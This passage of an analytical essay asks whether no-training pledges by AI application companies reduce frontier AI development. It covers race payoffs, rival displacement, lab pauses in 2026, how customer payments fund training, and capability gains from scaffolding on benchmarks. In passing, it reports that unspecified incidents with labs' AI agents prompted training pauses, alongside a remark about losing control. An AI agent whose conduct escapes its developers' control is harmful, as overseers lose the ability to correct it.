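A player should build if it expects the other to build, because −6 is better than −10, and hold back if it expects the other to hold back, because 0 is better than −1. A promise can therefore matter a lot if the other side believes it, since it changes what that side wants to do.

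The result depends on the chance of disaster, *p*. Building alone yields 9 − 20*p*, building alongside the other player yields −1 − 10*p*, and holding back while the other builds always yields −10. With Grace's payoffs, a player should therefore build whatever the other does if *p* is below 45%, never build if it is above 90%, and copy the other in between. Grace made up the payoffs, and she points out that human extinction would be a loss far greater than ten times the cost of the research. In the real world too, two labs with identical incentives can disagree about whether they are in an arms race because they disagree about *p*.

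Anthropic and its critics may disagree in this way. Amodei thinks developers can make the risks very small with the right choices. Someone who believes that will see AI development as close to an ordinary race, in which holding back only means losing.

Grace also built a more elaborate spreadsheet model in which two players divide their effort between capabilities and safety. The more a player invests in capabilities relative to the other, the more likely it is to build AGI first. Each player benefits from its own safety work and from a fraction of the other's.

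One of her examples seems to clearly favor racing. AGI built without enough safety work has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The opponent puts everything into capabilities and has a 5% chance of wasting the opportunity even if its AGI is safe. The player has a 50% chance of winning if it puts nothing into safety, and no chance if it puts everything into safety. Half of the player's safety work carries over to the opponent.

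In this model, the player should still put everything into safety, as a rough calculation shows. If both race, there is a 14% chance of doom or lock-in. The opponent also wins half the time, and its winning carries a 5% risk of a poor outcome, which brings the total risk to about 16%. If the player does only safety work, the opponent always wins but gets halfway to full safety. This cuts the 14% to about 7%, and the 5% risk from the opponent winning brings the total to about 12%.

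The answer would change if the opponent used less of the safety work. If the opponent ignored all of it, the player would lose the race and the risk would stay at 14%, plus the full 5%. Grace says that these models of the race probably aren't very good, and claims only that it is far from obvious whether a player should go faster or slower. This answers someone who treats the need to race as self-evident, but it isn't evidence that any particular lab should stop.

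The example also shows that a player who gives up the race can still help by doing safety work that the winner adopts. This fits Ought's hope that developers would copy its method of breaking tasks into steps. By this reasoning, a company doesn't help if it only stays out of training and produces nothing that frontier developers use to make their models safer.

### What is known about the size of *L*

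A search for estimates of *L* in AI found none. Grace offers indirect evidence from technologies that people could have pursued much faster but did not. Scientists held back some early experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, and agreed on lasting limits at the Asilomar conference. Countries have barely pursued human cloning or genetic modification of people, although Grace thinks these could make a country more competitive and knows of no explicit agreement between countries to avoid them. A man in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison.

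If *L* were always close to 1, countries that held back would have seen others rush ahead. Mostly, others did not, which suggests that restraint can spread without a treaty. But Grace's examples involve regulators, professional norms or public disgust, which hold back many actors at once, so they do not show what happens when one company abstains and its competitors face no new obstacle.

She also points out that opportunities can go unused. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. A developer who kept quiet about a discovery like that might have had an *L* near zero for a decade. Rival AI labs can mostly see the same opportunities at the same time, so the comparison overstates the case for restraint.

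Anthropic had an early version of Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but chose not to release it for fear of starting an arms race. According to NDTV, Amodei said that a couple of other companies could also see how powerful the models were. Anthropic waited until a rival had released a model, and he said that "probably the world gained a few months". He thinks the company probably lost its lead in consumer AI by waiting.

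This matches the example of the leader and the follower. One company's restraint delayed the race only until the next company moved. The evidence is weak, because the estimate comes from the head of Anthropic, which would deserve the credit if it is true, and nobody can test what would have happened if Anthropic had released Claude in 2022. Anthropic also held back a release, not the training of a model, so the case is better evidence of how rivals respond to products than of how they respond to a halt in research.

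### The delays of 2026

In late summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training after incidents involving their AI agents. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of a letter about pacing the frontier, which both companies had endorsed within hours of its publication. Roon, a popular commentator many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, asked whether this was a success for pacing and hoped that next time the companies would act before losing control of anything.

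Two rivals paused within weeks of each other, possibly because one influenced the other. But each also had trouble with its own agents, which would explain the pauses even if neither company cared what the other did. The letter and the incidents came so close together that nobody outside the companies can separate their effects.

Better evidence of imitation comes from September, when Amodei asked companies to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with access like that of an employee. Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (quoted in Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*), and also supported independent evaluators. OpenAI made the same commitment as Anthropic. Since then, according to thezvi, the labs have let evaluators in but not given them the full access the labs promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. So a rival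 did copy a safety practice, but giving up a training run would be a much larger sacrifice.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the pre-training, or initial training, of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay is a more direct test of whether other developers would follow. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it and that the company wanted to improve its security and alignment first. WPXI reported that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

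The company had also transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that more than 100 others were to follow. This matters for displacement because researchers whom a lab moves to safety work are not available to its rivals, whose capabilities teams they might join if they left.

Anthropic will also experiment with a 14-day wait after it trains any model that advances the frontier. During the wait, staff may not use the new model for research that would make future models more capable, but they may use it for security, alignment and safety work once the company has cleared it for internal use. Amodei wants legislation to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for models with significantly greater capabilities. If a lab trained such a model every three months, a 14-day wait would cover about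 15% of each cycle, and a 90-day wait would cover all of it. The rule would slow the use of AI to build AI but not stop it, because researchers could still use the previous model during the wait.

Anthropic gave up less than six weeks' worth of its total work. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) noted that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some of the delay. A few weeks earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that speed, a year with six weeks missing would still bring almost 1.8 times as much progress as the previous year.

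OpenAI published a statement a few hours after Amodei's essay. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would rise as safety improves. They also asked that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. To help set the thresholds, OpenAI would publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a "real competitive cost". OpenAI announced no new delay to match Anthropic's, and wrote that continuing to build smarter AI was imperative.

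A search of coverage from the first few days found no other lab that postponed its training in response or visibly sped up to take advantage. A few days is too short a time to tell, because labs rarely publish their training schedules, and a rival that used the six weeks to get ahead might show it only when it released a model months later. OpenAI's remark about a competitive cost is a claim about its own losses, and it gave no figure for work that went to someone else.

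Investors did not react as though the delay would help Anthropic's competitors. The company's shares, which had begun trading eleven days earlier, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. A one-day price change in a newly listed share is weak evidence, but it counts slightly against the idea that a short delay must be ruinous.

Amodei thinks voluntary commitments are insufficient because a single company that ignores the standards could endanger the public. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes Anthropic's own measures as experiments that the company has not made permanent. If a law slowed every frontier developer in the country, none could take up work that another had to postpone. Work could still move abroad, so Amodei combines the proposal for such a law with controls on chip exports to China.

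All the companies in these episodes were training frontier models when they held back, so their rivals had reason to care. A literature-search company's promise not to train frontier models would not change training schedules at OpenAI or Anthropic. If its example influences anyone, it will be similar firms, such as other application companies rich enough to consider training their own models. The 2026 delays provide no evidence of how those firms would respond.

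## Whether customers' spending pays for stronger models

An application company that trains no models usually buys them from companies that do, and those companies can spend its money on training. The job-seeker in the discussion of Soares's request had this worry about firms that earn money for OpenAI. If an application company pays enough, it might cause more frontier training by buying models than it prevents by not building them.

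Outsiders can now quantify the link between customers' spending and stronger models for one supplier, Anthropic. In October 2026 it published its prospectus, the document a company must release before it sells shares to the public.

### From a subscription to a training run

Suppose a researcher pays $100 for a literature-search tool, and the company behind it spends $30 of that (an invented figure) on calls to Anthropic's Claude. The company can buy Claude directly from Anthropic or through a cloud provider. According to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through Amazon and Google, which kept about 16 cents of each dollar. If the company bought through one of them, that would be nearly $5 of the $30. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) points out that Amazon and Google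 invest in Anthropic and also compete with it, so some of that money may still reach frontier training.

Anthropic then has to pay to run the model. In the first half of 2026 it took in $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). That left about 85 cents of each dollar, or 66 cents after marketing and partner fees. In the same period it spent an estimated $5.93 billion or more on computing for training, research and its own use of Claude. That is about 36 cents per dollar of revenue, so about $11 of the researcher's $100 would go to this computing.

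The $5.93 billion is an estimate by Tom's Hardware, because Anthropic treats its computing as one shared pool and does not disclose how that pool is divided. The figure also includes the computing used when staff use Claude for everyday work, and excludes researchers' salaries. It is a rough guide to what training costs, but probably the best available.

### A formula for the contribution

The training money that a supplier gets from each dollar a customer spends is

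*T* = *m* × *s* × *a*

where *m* is the supplier's gross margin (the share of revenue left after serving customers), *s* is the share of that margin it puts into training, and *a* is the share of the sales that it would not otherwise have made.

For Anthropic in the first half of 2026, *m* was 0.85. Research computing was $5.93 billion, or 43% of the $13.91 billion margin, so *s* was about 0.43 if all of that computing counts as training. If half of the sales were additional, which is a guess, *T* is 0.85 × 0.43 × 0.5, or about 18 cents. Using the lower margin of 66% gives the same result because *s* rises to 55%.

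A year earlier the result would have been much smaller. In the first half of 2025 Anthropic kept only 12 cents of each dollar of sales after serving costs, so at most 12 cents could have gone to training. It spent about $1.2 billion on training, research and internal use but had only $0.14 billion left from sales to pay for it, and investors paid for the rest. In 2024 the margin was minus 94%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025). Each dollar of sales cost Anthropic $1.94 in servers, so on this formula its customers were using up money that could have gone into training. A company that bought the same service throughout would have started adding to Anthropic's training budget after first reducing it, without changing anything it did.

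OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, based on a statement that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. Customers therefore covered at most 38% of OpenAI's costs that year. Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. These totals don't separate training from serving, so we can't calculate *m* or *s* from them, and they are too old to show whether OpenAI's margins have since improved as Anthropic's did.

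### What one more dollar changes

The 36 cents is an average over all of Anthropic's customers. A company deciding whether to buy needs to know the effect of its own purchase, which can differ greatly from that average.

Anthropic's prospectus describes a "compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". If one customer stays away, another will use the capacity, so *a* is close to zero. Serving a customer may even take chips away from researchers, since both use the same pool.

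This holds only while the amount of computing is fixed. AI companies often have to buy capacity before they know what demand will be, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains, and Anthropic does so 12 to 18 months ahead. Sales in late 2026 can therefore affect how many chips it has in 2028. When Anthropic (2026) announced a large order with Google and the chip company Broadcom, its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said the capacity would serve a growing customer base and also enable Claude "to define the frontier of AI development". Chips that Anthropic orders because it expects more customers can also train its next model.

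Anthropic can add computing at short notice too, but it pays more. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, about half of the $9.86 billion total that the research firm Sacra reports for the quarter. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this was the main reason Anthropic gave for going from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Anthropic earns a below-average margin on a customer whose demand forces it to rent at these prices.

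If many customers left Anthropic next year, it could use the chips that had served them for training. By November it had committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing, and it owes much of this whether or not it uses the capacity. But it could not keep using the chips this way indefinitely, because it would still have to pay for them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars for it to recoup its commitments.

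The value of *a* also depends on what the application company's users would do without its product. Some might subscribe to Claude directly. If a researcher cancels a $20 Claude subscription to use a search tool that passes only $5 on to Anthropic, the tool has reduced Anthropic's revenue. Others might use a rival tool that buys from OpenAI, so their choice of tool would move money between two frontier developers but have little effect on the developers' combined spending. We can't tell from the prospectus how common these cases are, and their frequency will differ between a tool that replaces a chatbot and one that brings in people who had never paid for AI.

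### Comparing purchases with the training a firm gives up

A literature-search company that never planned to train a model buys the same models with or without a no-scaling policy. The policy therefore has no effect on frontier spending, but the company's business may. If the company spends $5 million a year on Claude, and *T* is 18 cents, it adds about $0.9 million a year to Anthropic's training budget. A promise not to train doesn't answer this objection to the company's business, because the company has given up no planned training to offset this.

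For a company that would otherwise have trained a frontier model, let *F* be the training money it gives up and *B* the extra amount it spends on suppliers' models as a result. Rivals take up a share *L* of the forgone training, as with displacement in general. The policy then changes total frontier spending by

*BT* − *F*(1 − *L*)

The table works this out for three imaginary companies, in millions of dollars a year, with *T* at 18 cents.

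| Company | Training given up (*F*) | Extra purchases (*B*) | Added to suppliers' training | Net change if rivals take up nothing | Net change if rivals take up 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces most of its planned model with free open ones | 50 | 10 | 1.8 | −48.2 | −3.2 |
| Replaces its planned model with a supplier's | 50 | 40 | 7.2 | −42.8 | +2.2 |
| Has a very popular product and buys heavily | 100 | 500 | 90 | −10 | +80 |

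If rivals replace none of the training the company gives up, the policy lowers total spending on training whenever the company gives up more than 18 cents of training for each extra dollar it spends on other companies' models. If rivals replace 90% of that training, the company has to give up more than $1.80 per extra dollar. The policy is therefore most likely to raise total training spending when the company's product uses a lot of AI but the company would have trained only a modest model of its own.

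Money is also an imperfect measure of risk. If a dollar moves from a company far behind the frontier to the leading developer, total spending stays the same, but the most advanced systems may arrive sooner. A company that had planned to build only a small specialised model gives up no frontier training by not building it, so *F* should be zero however much that model would have cost.

Deployment organisations can fairly reply that one buyer is small. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, and more than 1,900 of those brought in at least $1 million. Anthropic's sales over that year were about $35 billion, so a customer that paid $1 million supplied about 0.003% of them. But a small company also does only a small amount of good, so its contribution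 to Anthropic's sales should be weighed against that good. Small bills can also grow quickly. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), a group of customers that spent $100 a year earlier would now be spending about $900.

The reply fails for the largest buyers. *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, by Muppidi and Hirsch, reports that five customers, which Anthropic has not named, supplied roughly 25% of its revenue in the nine months to September. That is about $8.3 billion, or an average of $1.7 billion each. If 18 cents of each dollar went to training, each customer would have added an average of about $300 million.

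### Whether investors would pay anyway

Frontier developers also raise money from investors, who might pay for training even if customers stopped. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to the filing quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Its first public share sale in November raised another $81 billion, WPXI reported. Nearly all the money was to go to Anthropic rather than to earlier shareholders, because the company itself was selling 801 million of the 825 million shares on offer, according to the terms set out two days before trading began in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

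With reserves like these, Anthropic could train its next model even if it lost much of its sales. But in 2026 it has hardly needed investors' money to run its business. Sacra reports that Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of the year, after a $2 billion shortfall a year earlier. That measure can leave out some spending on equipment, but it suggests that customers now pay for most of the research that investors used to fund.

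Investors also fund AI developers, because they expect customers to pay. Epoch AI, a research institute, describes a deal in which funds led by the investment firm Apollo agreed to lend $34.5 billion for chips that Anthropic will use. The lenders are relying on Anthropic's contract payments, with the chips as collateral. If sales fell for long enough to put those payments in doubt, lenders would presumably hesitate to finance more chips. So investors would probably keep providing capital if a few customers left, but not if most did.

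Growth could therefore contribute more to training than the formula shows. Anthropic's $81 billion share sale amounts to $2.31 for every dollar it had earned from customers in the year to September, more than six times the 36 cents that went into research computing. This ratio doesn't measure the effect of one more dollar of sales, since investors were buying expected growth and the shares would have sold anyway. But if an extra dollar of sales raised even a tenth as much, it would bring in 23 cents, more than the 18 cents from the formula. Anthropic might leave the money in the bank, though, as it has with most of what it raised before.

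The formula's negative result for 2024 is misleading because it leaves out customers' effect on investment. Anthropic lost money on each sale that year, but its revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in the company, and Google has committed up to $40 billion. Early customers may have helped to attract that investment even though Anthropic served them at a loss.

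### ChatGPT and its competitors

A successful product can also persuade other companies to build models. OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 is the obvious test, because it required no new large model. OpenAI took a model from its existing GPT-3.5 series, post-trained it for conversation and gave it a simple chat interface. It had already finished GPT-4's initial training that August. The work on ChatGPT was the kind a deployment organisation might do with someone else's model.

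ChatGPT had a million users within five days. In December the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Microsoft announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023. In February it added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and Google announced a chatbot called Bard. Anthropic, which had held Claude back, released it in March. In April Google merged its two main AI laboratories, and in May it said the combined laboratory was training a new model, Gemini.

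The first reactions were products. Bard initially ran on a version of LaMDA, which Google had presented in 2021, so Google too was applying an existing model. Larger investments in training followed within months. Google had been building large language models for years and would surely have built another, and nobody can say how much later or smaller it would have been without ChatGPT. Still, the speed of the response strongly suggests that the launch influenced some companies' plans. A company can therefore set off a round of scaling by releasing a product, even if the product itself required no scaling.

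ChatGPT had such an effect partly because it revealed a demand that rivals had underestimated. A tool for searching academic papers was unlikely to do that. Most new applications today wouldn't do it either, because every competitor can already read in a prospectus how much customers spend on AI. The risk is greater for a product that opens up a use nobody has yet paid for, and an ambitious deployment organisation hopes to find such uses.

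### Selling to frontier developers

Some companies sell services to frontier developers, so the developer pays the company and the formula doesn't apply. The effect on training then depends on how much the service helps the developer. If a developer pays $10 million for a tool that cuts its training costs by $30 million, it has $20 million more to spend on training.

The founder of an AI company discussed this problem with a critic on a forum. The company works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and was exploring ways to use it in training. The founder promised not to work on self-improving superintelligence and was surprised that this needed saying. The critic replied that the leading AI companies had openly said they were aiming for that within two or three years, and asked whether the promise would therefore rule out selling to them.

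The critic's description fits at least one of these companies. After reading Anthropic's prospectus, thezvi concluded that the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. In the November version, Rijo found new wording about the risk that Anthropic might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

The founder thought sales to frontier developers were very unlikely, for commercial reasons. There are only a few such buyers, and any of them would want exclusive rights, so a deal would have to be enormous. At that price, a buyer would have good reason to develop the technique itself, especially as the work is close to what it already does best. The best techniques would also probably require major changes to how a developer trains its models, so they would be hard to sell without revealing how they work.

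Even so, the founder would not promise to turn these customers away. The company might want to sell them tools for monitoring a model while it runs, which the founder considered almost certainly benign. If it found a training technique that reliably made models safer, the technique would be useless unless someone applied it to the models that mattered. The founder also wanted to be free to sell intermediate techniques that help with alignment but add a small, bounded amount of capability, such as ones that reduce how often a model makes up false statements.

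The argument for monitoring tools is persuasive, because a company that sold them only to users of weak models would miss the models that most need monitoring. The exception for small gains in capability is harder to accept. A more truthful model is easier to sell and more useful for research, and the founder did not say who would decide whether a gain was small enough.

The critic was partly reassured but said a frontier developer could also buy the whole company, which would avoid most of the commercial obstacles. The critic also wondered how else the investors expected to make money, since frontier training seemed to be the main way to profit. The founder had admitted that it was still unclear how a good technique would eventually reach the models that mattered. So for now, the promise covers only the company's own work, and its customers could still use its techniques to build self-improving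 AI.

### What buyers can do about it

A deployment organisation can avoid paying frontier developers by running open-weight models. If it runs them on its own computers, the models' maker receives nothing and *T* is zero. If it rents computers from Google or Amazon, some of the money goes to companies that train or finance frontier models, though they earn it for the hardware and would earn it from any other tenant. Wide use of open models may also help their makers attract investors, but there seem to be no figures for this effect.

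Elicit's experience suggests that switching entirely to open models could make a product worse. In 2024 it still paid for closed models because no open model could do its hardest tasks well enough. An organisation could at least use paid models only for such tasks, as Elicit did, and so pay frontier developers less for the same service.

Customers can also press their suppliers to be more careful. They have some influence over prices. Nolan reports that lower prices and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) warned in June that Anthropic's revenue could suffer if companies cut their spending on AI, which many of its customers can do at any time because they have no long-term contract.

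There is much less evidence that customers have used this influence to improve safety. Amodei claims that customers help spread responsible practices, but he heads a company that uses safety as a selling point. A customer that spends $1 million has little bargaining power while others are waiting for the same chips. The five largest customers could probably get safety conditions into their contracts if they asked, but Anthropic does not name them, so outsiders cannot tell whether any have done so.

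## How much capability can be added without training a larger model

A company that buys all its models can still build a system more capable than any of them. It can post-train a model, build scaffolding around it, or use more inference compute on each question.

### One question, three ways to improve the answer

Suppose a literature-search company wants a model to report what share of participants dropped out of a medical trial. The trial report gives the enrollment as 240 people. Several pages later, a table shows that 31 people left the treatment group and 17 left the comparison group, so the dropout rate is 48 out of 240, or 20%. The model often answers 13% because it finds the 31 and misses the 17.

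With post-training, the company changes the model's weights. It collects a few thousand trial reports with their correct dropout rates. The model answers each one, and a training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct answer more likely. Reinforcement learning needs only a program to check the final number. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that ended in correct answers more common. Afterwards the model tends to look for both groups without being told to. Each answer costs no more than before, but the improvement may not extend to other questions.

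Scaffolding splits a task into steps without changing the model's weights. For example, a program can search a trial report for every passage about people leaving the trial, prompt the model to copy out the number for each group, and send the numbers to a calculator. It then prompts the model to check whether any group is missing. The model no longer has to find the numbers, add them and divide in one step.

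The company can also use more inference compute, either by letting the model reason at length before it answers or by asking the same question many times and picking one of the answers. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. If its attempts are independent, the majority of 21 answers will be right about 83% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, voting makes it less accurate, and the majority will be right only about 17% of the time. Software that can recognise a correct answer helps much more. With it, even a model that is right 20% of the time will succeed within ten attempts about 89% of the time.

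Companies usually combine these methods, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes. A scaffold that makes six calls also uses more inference compute than a single call, and developers use post-training to teach models to use tools and reason for longer.

### Early estimates in units of training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) proposed a common unit for these gains, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a developer trains a model with training compute *C*, and a new tool raises its score on a test from 50% to 60%. If a model without the tool would need training compute *C*′ to score 60%, the gain is *C*′/*C*. A gain of 5 means the tool raised the score as much as five times the training compute would have.

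Davidson and colleagues used published scores rather than running their own experiments, so they could often estimate only the minimum gain. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the far larger GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

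| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| An agent that plans, remembers and retries | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
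| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other language tests | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques in the survey improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The compute for training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000. Davidson and colleagues concluded that far more organisations could improve capabilities this way than could afford to train a frontier model.

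The unit can mislead because a technique may improve only some skills, whereas a larger training run tends to improve most of them at once. InstructGPT's fine-tuning was worth thousands of times more training compute on one skill and nothing on many others. A company also can't multiply the gains in the table together, because nobody had worked out how much the techniques add in combination.

### One researcher passes the leading models

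ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles from ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI on problems that people find easy. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two guesses. Some AI systems have failed each puzzle, but at least two ordinary people have solved it.

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a solver that Land built alone over several months. He trained no models and paid for calls to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The solver collects up to 29 attempts at each puzzle. In some attempts a model reads the grids as text, in others it sees them as a picture, and in the rest it writes a program that performs the transformation. GPT-5.2 then reads all the attempts together three times and proposes the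 two most likely answers.

On puzzles that ARC Prize keeps from the public, Land's solver scored 72.9%, which was the highest result on the foundation's verified leaderboard. It cost $38.99 per puzzle, or roughly $4,700 for all 120. GPT-5.2, the strongest of the three models, scored 52.9% on its own at $1.90 per puzzle. The solver added 20 percentage points for about 20 times the cost.

His records of a separate run on public puzzles show where some of the gain came from. At least one attempt was right for 144 of the 167 test grids, and the solver got 128 right in the end. Comparing the attempts' reasoning solved seven more grids than a majority vote would have. On one grid, GPT-5.2 picked out the only correct attempt, even though twelve attempts agreed on one wrong answer and eight on another.

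Land ran the finished system only once on each set of puzzles. He also did not test whether GPT-5.2 would have done as well with the same money spent on repeated ordinary attempts, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the system's design and how much from inference compute.

The lead was already shrinking when he published. He had submitted the solver in December 2025, and by the time ARC Prize announced the score in February, newer models had narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost. Much cheaper systems caught up too. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on a private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at $0.20 each. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that the next winner scored 91.25% and that every winning system can run offline. Faisal credits symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, in which a system adjusts to a puzzle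 while working on it. Some systems of this type update their weights for every puzzle, which would presumably break a promise not to post-train.

### The same model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small video games that have no instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then win. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on games it keeps private, running the same weights in two harnesses.

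The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own way of managing memory, which keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it grows too long. These are some of the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with costs rounded to the nearest $100:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
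|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The table separates the effect of reasoning from the effect of scaffolding unusually well. In the Standard harness, raising reasoning effort from low to maximum added 45 points. The total bill fell, perhaps because a model that plans better wastes fewer moves. In the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort made little difference. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

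It is debatable whether the adapter made Astra more capable. In July, OpenAI studied the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

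ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool already used both settings, so the new harness added nothing for their users. The official score had been too low. This explanation favors OpenAI, but it fits what ARC Prize later found with Astra.

Outsiders have achieved a similar jump without the developer's help. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Claude Opus 5 running in an open-source harness, compared with 30.16% in ARC Prize's own test. The harness writes every board and move to a log file. The model searches the log with ordinary commands and writes small programs to test its ideas, 734 of them over 25 games. The design comes from *PRO-LONG* (2026), a research framework that records everything an agent does and lets it search the record with code.

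The vendor reported the 99.95% score itself. The 25 games also appear to be the public ones, so part of the difference from 30.16% may come from the choice of games. Strands Agents adds that Nvidia reached 100% with the same model in another harness. SnipVote's *Nvidia just showed that the harness, not the AI model* (2026), a digest of a TechCrunch story, dates Nvidia's result to August, shortly before OpenAI released Astra. If these figures are accurate, scaffolding raised an older model's score to about the level its successors would reach. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a provider adapter by December, but there was almost no room for improvement over Astra's 99.9%.

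### A mathematics system and the models that followed it

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. In May 2026, *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues) reported that a Google system had solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that much of the system runs on, had scored 19%.

The co-mathematician organises calls to standard Gemini models like a small research group and involves no special training. A coordinating agent divides a project into lines of work, for which other agents search the literature, write code and attempt proofs. Reviewer agents check the results and send faulty ones back. In a separate internal test, Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to solve a problem about tilings by pure theory, while the co-mathematician turned it into a logic puzzle that existing software could solve.

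Epoch AI ran the FrontierMath test, and the developers never saw the problems. But Epoch AI gave the co-mathematician up to 48 hours per problem and did not apply the usual limit on how much text a model can generate. Zheng and colleagues say their system probably cost more to run than the other models, but they give no figure. The extra 29 points therefore reflect both better organisation and more inference compute.

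A new model passed this score within weeks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Fable 5 solved 88% of Tier 4 in Epoch AI's standard scaffold. Epoch AI had corrected the problem set in the meantime, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but much of the 40-point gap probably comes from the better model.

These cases suggest that scaffolding often brings a capability forward by weeks or months. Someone can then use the same scaffold with the next model, but researchers disagree about how much it will help. Land expects his method to raise the scores of stronger models too, but by less and less. Goemans, Dan Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that simple additions lose their value as models improve, while complicated systems with many tools may gain more from a better model. The results so far can't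 settle this, because the newest models score close to 100% on these tests, so scaffolding has little room to raise their scores.

Land trained no model, but for a time his system had the best verified score on ARC-AGI-2. Even a short lead like this matters for a promise not to pass the frontier.

### Whether the gains carry over to other work

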